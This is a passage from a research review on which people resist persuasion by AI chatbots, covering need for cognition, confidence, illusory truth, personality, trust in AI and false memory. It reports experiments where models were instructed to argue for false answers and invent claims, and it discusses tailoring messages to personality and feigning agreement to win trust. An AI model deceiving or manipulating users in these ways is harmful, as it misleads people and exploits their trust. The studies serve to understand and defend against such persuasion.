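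Pennycook and Rand's account and Kahan's are easier to reconcile than their disagreement suggests, because discernment and myside bias are separate quantities and the same person can be high in both. Reflective people are better on average at telling true headlines from false ones, but they are as willing as anyone to give their own side the benefit of the doubt. A reflective partisan may therefore resist a chatbot that argues for the other party and still accept a false claim from one on their own side.

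### Getting people to think

If thinking itself produces the discernment, giving people time to think should improve it. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested this by asking people to judge each headline quickly while holding a visual pattern in memory, then letting them reconsider without a time limit. Reconsidering lowered belief in false headlines and left belief in true ones about the same. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who were hurried became worse at telling true from false, but no more inclined to answer either way.

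These experiments are better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers decided who had time to think. They also suggest why AI replies packed with claims might be a problem. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes the usual explanation, that people fall back on intuition when they get a lot of information quickly.

A simpler approach is the accuracy prompt, which only reminds people that accuracy matters, for example by asking them to rate one unrelated headline before they see others. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that these prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% compared with a control group, while their intention to share true headlines changed little.

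The prompt makes people more discerning about what they share, but the reason it works limits how much it can help in a persuasive conversation. According to Pennycook and Rand, it works because many people can already tell that a headline is doubtful but aren't thinking about it when they press "share". A chatbot that has spent ten minutes supplying evidence changes what people believe to be accurate. Reminding them to care about accuracy would then do little, because they would sincerely believe the false claim.

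General advice to think hard may not be enough either. In the AI experiments described next, all participants were instructed to think critically and told that the adviser might be wrong. Most still took its advice when they were unsure of the answer. The instruction may have helped somewhat, but there was no comparison group without it. Participants in the first experiment also used little of their time, talking for an average of 1.2 of the five minutes allowed for each question.

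### Need for cognition against an AI adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested need for cognition in people talking to an AI that was trying to change their answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. In one question, they had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. In the first experiment, people got 49% right, no better than guessing, because the researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong.

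Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. Some people in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all of the first four conversations, half of them or none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

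In the first experiment, the last question was one people had been unsure about, and 79% switched answers. They switched about as often to false answers as to true ones. In the third experiment, the last question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, yet 42% of those who had a conversation changed to the wrong answer. Only people who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more wary of an adviser with a bad record.

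At the end of these three experiments, participants filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), a questionnaire designed to measure how easily people give in to persuasive techniques in general. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) assembled it from existing questionnaires in *We will make you like our research*. It has 54 items in ten subscales, one of which is need for cognition.

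When the three experiments were pooled, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition lowered the adviser's success by 3.9 percentage points and the shift in confidence by 3.6 points. No other subscale predicted the adviser's success as strongly, and the total score on all ten subscales predicted it only equally well. People who enjoyed advertising were somewhat easier to persuade, and perhaps so were people who said they act without planning, but neither association remained statistically significant after correction for the number of subscales tested. People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade.

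A difference of 3.9 points is small compared with the adviser's overall success rate. Across the first two experiments, the adviser succeeded in 84% of conversations about questions that people were unsure of. From that baseline, the estimate implies that someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition would give in about 80% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below average about 88%.

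The association may also be less reliable than it looks. Within single experiments, the questionnaire predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently, and the pooled analysis was not planned in advance. After the correction for ten subscales, the result for confidence remained statistically significant (p = .009), but the result for switching answers fell just short of significance (p = .054).

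Another problem is that people completed the questionnaire after an adviser had talked them into and out of several answers, and some had just learned that they were repeatedly wrong. Being persuaded may have lowered their opinion of themselves as thinkers and made them less likely to say that they enjoy hard problems. If so, low scores would be associated with being persuaded even if need for cognition gave no protection.

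The 3.9 points also measure resistance rather than discernment, because they average over true and false advice. In the first two experiments the adviser's last answer was true about half the time, and people who resisted a true answer stayed wrong. If people high in need for cognition resisted only false answers, their advantage on those answers would be larger than 3.9 points, but if they were simply more stubborn, they would have gained no accuracy.

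Another result counts against the idea that thinking harder helps people tell true advice from false. Jones and colleagues used the elaboration likelihood model to predict that people who had caught their adviser making mistakes would scrutinise its arguments more closely, so truth would help an unreliable adviser more than a reliable one. In the first experiment, the shift in confidence went in the opposite direction. This may be due to chance, because the comparison involved only 76 people and the result for switching answers was not significant, but it gives no sign that suspicion made people better at judging what the AI told them.

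### The opposite result for social issues

Talk2AI, a University of Trento project, found that people high in need for cognition reported more influence from AI. The 770 Italian adults in the study each had four weekly conversations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a model from DeepSeek or Mistral. Each person discussed one topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that AI more easily persuades people who enjoy thinking, trust language models, or are agreeable or extraverted.

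The two studies probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. Jones and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a conversation. In Talk2AI, people used a slider to rate how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Someone who enjoys thinking may notice more new points in a conversation and rate it as more influential for that reason, without changing their view. Carrillo and colleagues themselves interpret the slider as measuring a feeling of having been influenced. They also asked people how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, and most of those who started out highly convinced stayed that way over the four weeks.

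The chatbots in Talk2AI were not clearly trying to persuade anyone, either. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software added a hidden request to the participant's first message: "Please identify any fallacies in my arguments and point them out." Later requests kept the replies short and on topic. The model had no position to defend, so it could agree that the climate is warming and still criticise a participant's reasons for thinking so. The participant might then become more certain of the same conclusion and report that as a change of opinion.

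Talk2AI also had no control group that answered the questions without a conversation, or after a conversation about something else. People who see themselves as thinkers may say they have reconsidered things even without a conversation on the topic. Jones and colleagues also had no group without an adviser in these analyses, but random changes of mind are less likely to explain why people abandoned answers they were 95% sure of.

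Both results could also be right if the arguments differed in quality. The elaboration likelihood model allows need for cognition to either increase or decrease persuasion. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for a false answer, 94% of the conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when it argued for a true one. People who think hard may spot these false statements. In Talk2AI, the models criticised people's reasoning, and good criticism should persuade a careful thinker more than a careless one.

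But neither study varied the quality of the arguments, and there is little evidence that Talk2AI's arguments were good. An automatic classifier flagged fallacies in 14.5% of the models' messages, not much less than the 17% for participants' messages. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure people's need for cognition in advance, then randomly assign them to a chatbot with strong arguments or one with weak arguments. Some of the strong arguments should support false conclusions, because careful thought might not protect people against those.

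The type of question may matter too. People can sometimes work out the answer to a physics problem alone, which gives them a reason to resist advice that contradicts it. They can't check in the same way how much a country should spend on cutting emissions, and thinking longer may only turn up more considerations on each side. This would explain why careful thinkers are easier to persuade on social issues. It explains the result of Jones and colleagues less well, because people who could work out the answers should have accepted true advice more quickly and false advice more slowly, and these effects would partly cancel out in the average.

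Selection could also have affected the Talk2AI results. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the analysis included only the 770 who completed all four weeks of conversations and questionnaires. Each conversation required an opening statement of at least 50 words and nine further messages. People who dislike thinking had good reason to drop out, and those who stayed may have been unusual in other ways, such as how seriously they took the conversations.

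Both findings came from searching through many candidates. Jones and colleagues looked at ten subscales, and Carrillo and colleagues started with 58 features of the participants and conversations and used an algorithm to select the ones that best predicted the answers. A second statistical method gave similar results for Talk2AI, but it used the same 770 people, so the results could still be peculiar to that sample. The study by Jones and colleagues is the better guide to whether enjoying hard thinking protects against an AI that argues for a wrong answer, and its estimated effect is a few percentage points.

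## Prior knowledge and confidence

Careful thought helps more when people already know something about the subject. In the sourdough question, for example, anyone who understands doubling can raise an objection that is hard to answer. When Jones and colleagues had the AI argue for the tempting wrong answer, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations, compared with 8% of all conversations in which it argued for a false answer.

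But people don't always use what they know. A claim they have come across several times may feel true even if they once learned it was false. A chatbot can also present more facts than they can check against what they know, and someone who knows a subject well may still not know the particular study or statistic it mentions.

### Repetition and known falsehoods

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for publication bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with no reliable difference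 between true and false statements.

Psychologists long assumed that repetition makes a statement seem truer only when people don't know whether it is true. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) tested this with statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and found that repetition made even these seem truer.

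They also compared two models of how people judge a statement. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they rely on fluency and so answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" if they do neither. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they call a false statement true is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first, it is

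F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. In the knowledge-first model, people call a false statement true 5% of the time when it is new and 6% when it is repeated. In the fluency-first model, the share rises from 5% to 24%. People accept true statements about 95% of the time in both models, so repetition lowers discernment substantially only if fluency comes first.

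Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first model, but later research has not settled the question. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) told participants in three experiments roughly what share of the statements were true. The third experiment, which paid the most for correct answers, clearly favoured the fluency-first model. Even so, Schmidt and Heck could not rule out a knowledge-first model in which people find it easier to recognise a true statement than to refute a false one.

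*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion after adding blatantly false statements to the usual plausible ones. Repetition still had an effect on the blatantly false statements, but a smaller one, and the knowledge-first model fitted better. In a second experiment, giving people a relevant fact just before each statement made them much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

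Knowledge that is certain and comes to mind easily probably weakens the effect of repetition on belief, but neither such knowledge nor a firm general position on the subject reliably removes it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in people who accept the science that the claims contradict.

These experiments used lists of statements, so we can only infer that a chatbot would have the same effect by returning to its main claim in every reply. The inference is reasonable because perceived truth kept rising in an experiment with up to 27 repetitions (*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*), and Ye and colleagues found that rewording a statement did not reliably weaken the effect.

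The habit of judging whether a statement is true on first seeing it seems to reduce the effect. In studies where people did this, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 where they did an unrelated task and 0.47 where they just read or listened. Judging a statement may bring relevant knowledge to mind before the statement becomes familiar. The benefit seems to fade after about two days, and nobody could judge all 37 claims in a typical AI conversation this way. But a person could at least ask whether the claim that the conclusion depends on is true.

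### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts and resists change. Explaining resistance by strength would therefore be circular, so they measure other features of the attitude, such as how certain people are of it, how much it matters to them and how much they know about its subject. Certainty has the clearest support in research on advice. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that people give less weight to advice when they are confident in their own judgment and more when the task is difficult. GPT-4 also shifted weak opinions more than strong ones in its debates with people.

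In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in an answer were less likely to abandon it. To see whether this depended on the answer being right, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its past record could not explain the result. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people would switch to the AI's answer. Confidence ran from 0% (completely unsure) to 100%.

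| | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Began with the right answer | 82% | 60% |
| Began with the wrong answer | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made a difference of 22 points for right answers but only 6 for wrong ones, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. If confidence were plain stubbornness, it should have protected both equally well. Confident people who are right often have good reasons for their answer, which may help them find the flaw in a false argument, while confident people who are wrong have less to say against a true one.

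The third experiment also supports this interpretation. People who saw only a one-line hint and disagreed with it switched to true and false answers about equally often (25% and 32%). True answers had an advantage only when people could discuss the question.

The AI's arguments may also explain part of the pattern. When it argued for true answers, it used more mathematics and made far fewer false claims, so confident people who were wrong heard a better case than those who were right. Either way, confidence was associated with discernment as well as resistance. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they did not assign confidence at random, so people may have been more confident on questions where their answers were easier to defend.

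The protection was also limited. Even people who were 90% confident in the right answer would give it up in 60% of conversations. The protection may also be weaker against AI than against people. In the fourth experiment, where participants were about 90% confident on average, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

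Self-rated expertise gave no such protection, even though people who rated themselves higher in physics, logic or probability answered slightly more questions correctly and were slightly more confident. Those who rated themselves higher in probability were, if anything, easier to persuade. The ratings were probably too weak a measure of knowledge to reveal its effect, because the participants were undergraduates, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and accuracy rose by less than two percentage points with each unit of self-rated expertise. The result therefore does not show that physicists would be easy to mislead about physics.

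### Moral judgments

Many arguments have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't tell whether a confident person is being sensible or stubborn. Tamura and colleagues studied two such dilemmas with 56 younger adults and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley, killing one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge to his death.

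Participants rated how appropriate the sacrifice was, how confident they were and how difficult they found the judgment. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments for the opposite view, read these aloud and answered again. The second time, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma.

Less confident people were more likely to reverse their judgment in the switch dilemma. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reversal by 0.57, which would lower a 32% chance to about 21%. The association was weaker in the footbridge dilemma and fell just short of statistical significance. People who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, with odds about 1.4 times as high for each additional point of difficulty. Neither general trust in AI nor previous chatbot use predicted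 reversal in either dilemma.

Confidence predicted resistance among people of similar age and ability, but not between age groups. Older adults were more confident than younger ones, yet 39% of them reversed their answers in the switch dilemma, compared with 23% of the younger group.

The study's six-point rating scale had no midpoint, so a person who began near the middle could reverse by moving one point. Unsure people probably gave more of these middling answers, and no control group answered twice without seeing a counterargument. Some of the link between low confidence and reversal may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between answers. With only 42 reversals in one dilemma and 48 in the other, the study could also have missed a modest effect of trust. Because the arguments were recorded, it did not test whether confidence protects people from a chatbot that answers their objections.

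### Whether to trust yourself

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, about 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This matters for people who worry about manipulation, who are sometimes told to trust their own judgment. Suppose people hold 100 such answers, 55 of them right, and then talk to an AI. The table below applies the predicted persuasion rates at 90% confidence and assumes people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it.

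| What the AI does | Right answers if people never switch | Right answers if they switch at the predicted rates |
|---|---|---|
| Always argues for the truth | 55 | 90 |
| Always argues for a falsehood | 55 | 22 |
| Always disagrees with the person | 55 | 57 |

People who trust their own judgment avoid large losses when an AI misleads them, but they miss equally large gains when it is honest. If the AI always takes the opposite side, trusting themselves makes almost no difference. Advice to trust yourself is therefore useful only to people who have some reason to think the AI is misleading them.

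The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, so confidence looks less useful here than it usually is. Research on news gives a more balanced picture by separating confidence in a particular judgment from confidence in oneself. Lyons and colleagues found in 2021 that people who overestimated their ability to recognise false news were more susceptible to it. Overconfidence may also affect opinions. *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* describes earlier studies in which people who overestimated their understanding of policies held more extreme political attitudes.

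*Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* measured general confidence and confidence about particular headlines in the same people. It measured general confidence with a visual task unrelated to politics, designed so that people's confidence had little to do with their actual performance. People with high general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but people were more likely to be right about a particular headline when they felt confident about it. Feeling sure of one answer can reflect knowledge of that subject, whereas believing that one is hard to fool seems to go with worse judgment.

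Even confidence in a specific judgment stops indicating accuracy when the material is vague enough. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, participants were no more accurate about the ambiguous headlines they felt sure of than about the others. They still wanted less additional information when they felt sure, which makes people who are confidently wrong the least likely to discover their mistake.

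Confidence is therefore best understood as an imperfect marker of knowledge. It protects people mainly when they are right. It adds little protection when they lack knowledge, though it may make them somewhat more stubborn.

### Training calibration

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in *Training for Calibration* (1980) that people became better calibrated when they answered sets of 200 questions and received detailed feedback. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of task.

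Jones and colleagues tested whether people could learn how far to trust an AI adviser, and found that feedback about the adviser helped most when people were also confident in their own answer. In the third experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row argued against a correct answer that the participant was sure of. Without feedback on the earlier questions, 48% of people switched to its answer, and with feedback 21% did. In the first experiment, where participants were unsure about the last question, 61% followed the AI even though they had just seen it fail four times.

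Talking to the AI also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, average confidence in the last answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Confidence is therefore more useful as evidence if people note it before the conversation starts. No one has tested whether calibration training would reduce the influence of a misleading AI. Such training also depends on people learning the right answers soon afterwards, which seldom happens with political arguments or financial advice.

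## Personality, age and trust in AI

People's personality and age stay the same whatever the subject, while their confidence varies from question to question. If personality or age predicted resistance, researchers could identify vulnerable people before a conversation began, and so could anyone who wanted to exploit them. Trust in AI changes more easily than personality, but it is also a general attitude that people bring to every conversation.

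Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). Agreeableness has the most obvious connection with persuasion. Agreeable people dislike conflict, so they may give way to end an argument, sometimes without changing their minds. Carrillo and colleagues describe a theory called Computers as Social Actors, which predicts that people will follow social habits with any polite, responsive machine, even though nobody needs to protect a friendship with a chatbot.

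Trust affects how much people discount what they hear. A simple model of advice-taking is

new belief = old belief + w × (position argued for − old belief)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives the adviser. Suppose that someone is 40% confident in a claim and an AI argues that it is certainly true. With a weight of 0.3 their confidence rises to 58%, and with a weight of 0.1 it rises to only 46%. The result is the same whether the claim is true or false.

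Age may both strengthen and weaken resistance to AI persuasion. Older people have had longer to learn about politics, money and sales tactics, which should help them recognise a false claim. But memory for where information came from tends to decline with age, so an older person may remember a claim and forget that its source was unreliable.

### Age and false news

In the 31 headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues combined, older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were also more inclined to call headlines false. On Facebook, however, older people seem to spread more false news. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) found in *Less than you think* that Americans over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites around the 2016 election as the youngest adults did.

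These findings are compatible because the number of false articles someone shares depends on how many they see as well as how well they judge them. If a young person sees 20 false articles in a month and shares 5% of them, that makes one. An older person who follows politics more closely might see 100 and share 4%, which makes four, despite being slightly more careful with each. (These figures are invented.)

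Brashier and Schacter (2020) argue in *Aging in an Era of Fake News* that cognitive decline alone cannot explain what older people share online. They suggest that older people may care more about keeping in touch than about being accurate, and that limited experience of social media can make it harder for them to recognise sponsored posts and altered photographs. In a headline experiment, people see one item at a time and judge whether it is true, which removes most of these influences.

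### Personality, self-esteem and conspiracy thinking

The Big Five traits have no simple relationship with persuasion by people. In *Big Five Personality Traits and Responses to Persuasive Appeals*, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested messages that urged Americans to vote. Openness was associated with responding to appeals in general, while the other traits mattered only for certain kinds of appeal. Calvillo and colleagues (2021) found that agreeable, conscientious and open-minded people were better at telling true political headlines from false ones, and extraverts were worse. Open-minded people may therefore be both easier to persuade and better at recognising false news.

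McGuire's two-step account of persuasion may also explain why Rhodes and Wood found people with moderate self-esteem the easiest to influence. People with low self-esteem may be too distracted or withdrawn to take in much of a message, and people with high self-esteem take it in but trust their own opinions. The theory implies that if a patient chatbot could get people with low self-esteem to take in its message, they would become the easiest to influence.

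Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to see secret plots behind events. Imhoff, Lamberty and Klein (2018) found that it mostly changes whom people trust, rather than making them suspicious of every source. People high in this trait found powerful sources less credible and powerless ones more credible. They might therefore resist a chatbot that quotes the health ministry but believe one that claims to reveal what the ministry is hiding.

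### Trust in AI

The best evidence that people who distrust AI are harder for it to persuade comes from a study in which the AI was correcting people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group talked with it about a neutral subject. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second.

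The researchers tested eleven characteristics together, including age, education, religiosity and political orientation. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted how far people moved, and more trusting people moved further. Among people with minimal trust in AI, the median estimated effect was 9.8 points, about 70% of the average of about 14 points across the two experiments, weighted by their size.

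Conspiracy mentality made less difference. Belief still fell by about 9 points among the 10% of participants who endorsed the most conspiracy theories, and in a second analysis the median effect was about 15 points for the top 5%. These estimates differ too much to show whether such people were more resistant than average.

The journal *Science* has since issued a warning about this article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size, but the journal was still evaluating the correction when it issued the notice. Such errors could matter more for the trust estimates, which are based on fewer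 people than the main result.

Election experiments found a similar pattern. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada, people who talked to a model supporting Pierre Poilievre ended up about 10 points closer to him, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to one supporting Mark Carney. The researchers looked for who moved most using a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides participants into groups in which the effect differs. Of 19 characteristics, trust in AI was the most useful for dividing the Canadians, and the effect was larger among those who trusted AI more.

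This ranking reflects how often and how early the algorithm used each characteristic, not how many points it was worth. Lin and colleagues show the relationship as a curve and give no single figure for its size. They also explored it after the fact, in a part of the Canadian experiment that had only 766 people, so the result is better evidence for the relationship's direction than for its strength.

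In Poland, age was the strongest predictor of resistance, and the AI had less effect on older people. But in the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, older adults were more likely than younger ones to reverse their judgment in one of the two dilemmas. Older voters may have firmer views than younger ones about parties they have known for decades, but not about an unfamiliar moral puzzle.

### Studies in which trust made no difference

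*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play a language model in training. As in the trolley experiment, there was no detectable link between trust in AI and persuasion. People one standard deviation apart in trust differed by only 0.04 standard deviations in persuasion, which could easily be chance. In the Talk2AI study, trusting, agreeable and extraverted people did report being more influenced, but this was their own rating of how influenced they felt.

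*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that personality may affect trust without affecting persuasion. Agreeable and conscientious people trusted the AI more, but none of the Big Five traits predicted how far people's confidence in experts shifted after talking to it.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the effect of trust is small. If even people with minimal trust move 70% as far as the average participant, people slightly above and slightly below average trust must differ very little, and a small experiment will often miss the difference.

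People also rely on advisers they say they don't trust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had just seen an AI give four wrong answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most followed its next piece of advice. A questionnaire about AI in general probably predicts behaviour even less well than a rating of that specific adviser.

People can also come to trust an AI because it has been right before, which can make its false arguments more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question if it had been right on all four earlier ones, and 55% if it had been right on two. Its last answer was false about half the time. A good record made human advisers only slightly more persuasive (51% against 45%), perhaps because they explained even correct answers badly.

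### Knowledge and experience of AI

Knowing about AI and using it may have different effects. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed their concerns about genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. Their attitudes towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

The opposing effects appeared among the 556 people who initially saw the food as risky. Each additional point of self-rated AI knowledge, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.17-point larger gain in attitude, while each additional point of AI experience was associated with a 0.22-point smaller gain. Xi and colleagues suggest that people who understand AI find it less uncertain and so trust it more, while people who use it often have seen it make mistakes.

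A simpler explanation is that people whose attitudes started low may have risen more than people whose attitudes started high, whatever they knew about AI. Before the conversation, each point of AI knowledge went with an attitude 0.52 points lower, and each point of experience with an attitude 0.64 points higher. Afterward, both gaps were about a third smaller, as would happen if that were so. Regression to the mean would contribute to this, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without discussing the food. The knowledge and experience ratings probably also overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

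The finding on trust in science has a similar problem. In the whole sample, people who trusted scientists more shifted less after the conversation. The article's abstract attributes this to people who saw the food as risky, but the detailed results show a reliable effect only among people who already viewed it favourably, and who therefore had less room to become more favourable.

### Why distrust is a blunt protection

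Most of the evidence that distrust protects people from AI persuasion comes from dialogues about conspiracy theories in which the chatbot gave accurate information. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from these dialogues and rated 127 true and one misleading. People who resisted the AI because they distrusted it were therefore rejecting accurate information, and they probably missed a lasting benefit, since the average reduction in conspiracy belief persisted for at least two months.

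Whether distrust helps overall depends on how often the AI misleads. In the same team's later experiment, GPT-4o moved belief by 13.6 points when it argued for conspiracy theories and by 12.1 when it argued against them. If distrust reduced both effects by 30%, it would prevent about 4.1 points of false belief in a misleading conversation and about 3.6 points of correction in an honest one. It would then help overall only if more than about 47% of conversations were misleading.

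Someone talking to a stranger's political chatbot might reasonably expect that many, but someone asking an ordinary assistant about vaccines probably shouldn't. The calculation assumes that distrust weakens true and false arguments equally, which these experiments did not test. If distrustful people also examined the arguments more closely, distrust would work better than the calculation suggests. A warning about a particular chatbot may be more precise than general distrust, since Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without much reducing general trust in AI.

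### Messages matched to personality

Even if a trait doesn't make people easier to persuade in general, a persuader who knows about it might be able to use it. Research on fixed messages gives this idea some support. The work on AI-written advertisements for Rome and Nike found advantages for messages matched to personality, particularly for extraversion and openness. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to people's personality, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes the individual effects as small.

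Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found larger but less consistent effects. In their first experiment, GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. The 189 participants saw each pair of messages and marked which was more persuasive. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. Conscientious people had a stronger preference for the vaccine message written for them, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations.

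Participants generally preferred the vaccine message written for people low in openness, and this preference (0.82 to 1.01 standard deviations from neutral) was stronger than the effect of matching messages to personality. GPT-4 had also changed the content of the messages as well as their style. Its smartwatch advertisement for traditional people described health data, calls and payments, while its advertisement for open people focused on art and individuality. When Xu and colleagues later told the model which features to include, matching worked more reliably.

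Side-by-side ratings probably exaggerate the danger. Someone who sees two versions of a message can notice which suits them better, but the target of a real campaign sees only one. People can also prefer a message without changing their minds.

Matching the AI's personality to the user's had much less effect in live conversation. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that behaved like an extravert or an introvert. Matching participants' extraversion had little or no effect on how they rated the AI, and introverts found the introverted version less trustworthy and competent.

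Whether the AI shared the participant's opinion mattered far more. Participants rated an AI that agreed with them as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. This is partly to be expected, because people tend to find arguments for their own views convincing. But a chatbot could agree with someone on several subjects to gain their trust and then argue against them on another. Knowing a person's opinions may therefore help a persuader more than knowing their personality scores.

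### How much these traits explain

The highest estimate for opinion change comes from Talk2AI, where an algorithm using demographic, psychological and engagement data explained 34% of the variation in how much people said their opinion had changed. Some of that data came from what people wrote during and after the conversations, so it may partly reflect persuasion rather than predict it. The genetically modified food study has a higher figure, 71%, but this is for people's attitudes rather than how much they changed, and those attitudes depended heavily on how risky people already thought the food was.

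Traits explain much less of what people do after a single conversation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a difference of one standard deviation on the full persuasion questionnaire changed the AI's success rate by 3.9 percentage points. If the AI succeeded 70% of the time, the questionnaire would account for 0.039² / (0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.7%, of the variation in who gave in. No questionnaire could come close to 100%, because chance affects any single yes-or-no answer, but this one would be almost useless for identifying who will resist.

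Combining many characteristics can better separate more resistant groups from less resistant ones. In the conspiracy dialogues, the estimated fall in belief ranged from 6.6 points in the most resistant subgroup to 20.5 in the least resistant. The analysis found no subgroup that the AI failed to persuade.

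## False memories: who forms them and what reduces them

A person can reject everything a chatbot argues for and still pick up a false detail from the conversation. If they later remember it as something they saw or read themselves, their distrust of the chatbot won't help. In Flam's column *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who led several experiments on AI and memory, says people don't usually question their own memory.

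### How researchers produce false memories

The simplest method uses the word lists described earlier, in which words such as "bed" and "tired" lead people to remember "sleep". Psychologists call this the DRM task, after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. Participants study several lists, each built around one missing word. They then write down the words they remember, or pick them out of a longer list that also contains the missing words and unrelated ones. Although nobody suggests the missing word to them, people falsely remember it about 50% of the time, according to *Mindfulness and false memories* (Ayache, Abichou and colleagues, 2021).

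In the misinformation task, participants watch an event such as a theft, later read or hear an account of it that gets a few details wrong, and then answer questions about the original event. The misinformation effect is the loss of accuracy on the details that the account got wrong. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combined 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average person in a control group would do better than about 77% of misled people. But the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.83, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular situation. The effect was larger when the control group remembered the event well, probably because misled people then had more correct memories to lose.

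Leading questions can mislead people, as false accounts can. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" wrongly said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit". Other leading questions take a false detail for granted. For example, a question might ask whether there was a camera where the robbers left their car, when the robbers had no car. Someone answering it will think about the camera and may accept that there was a car without considering it.

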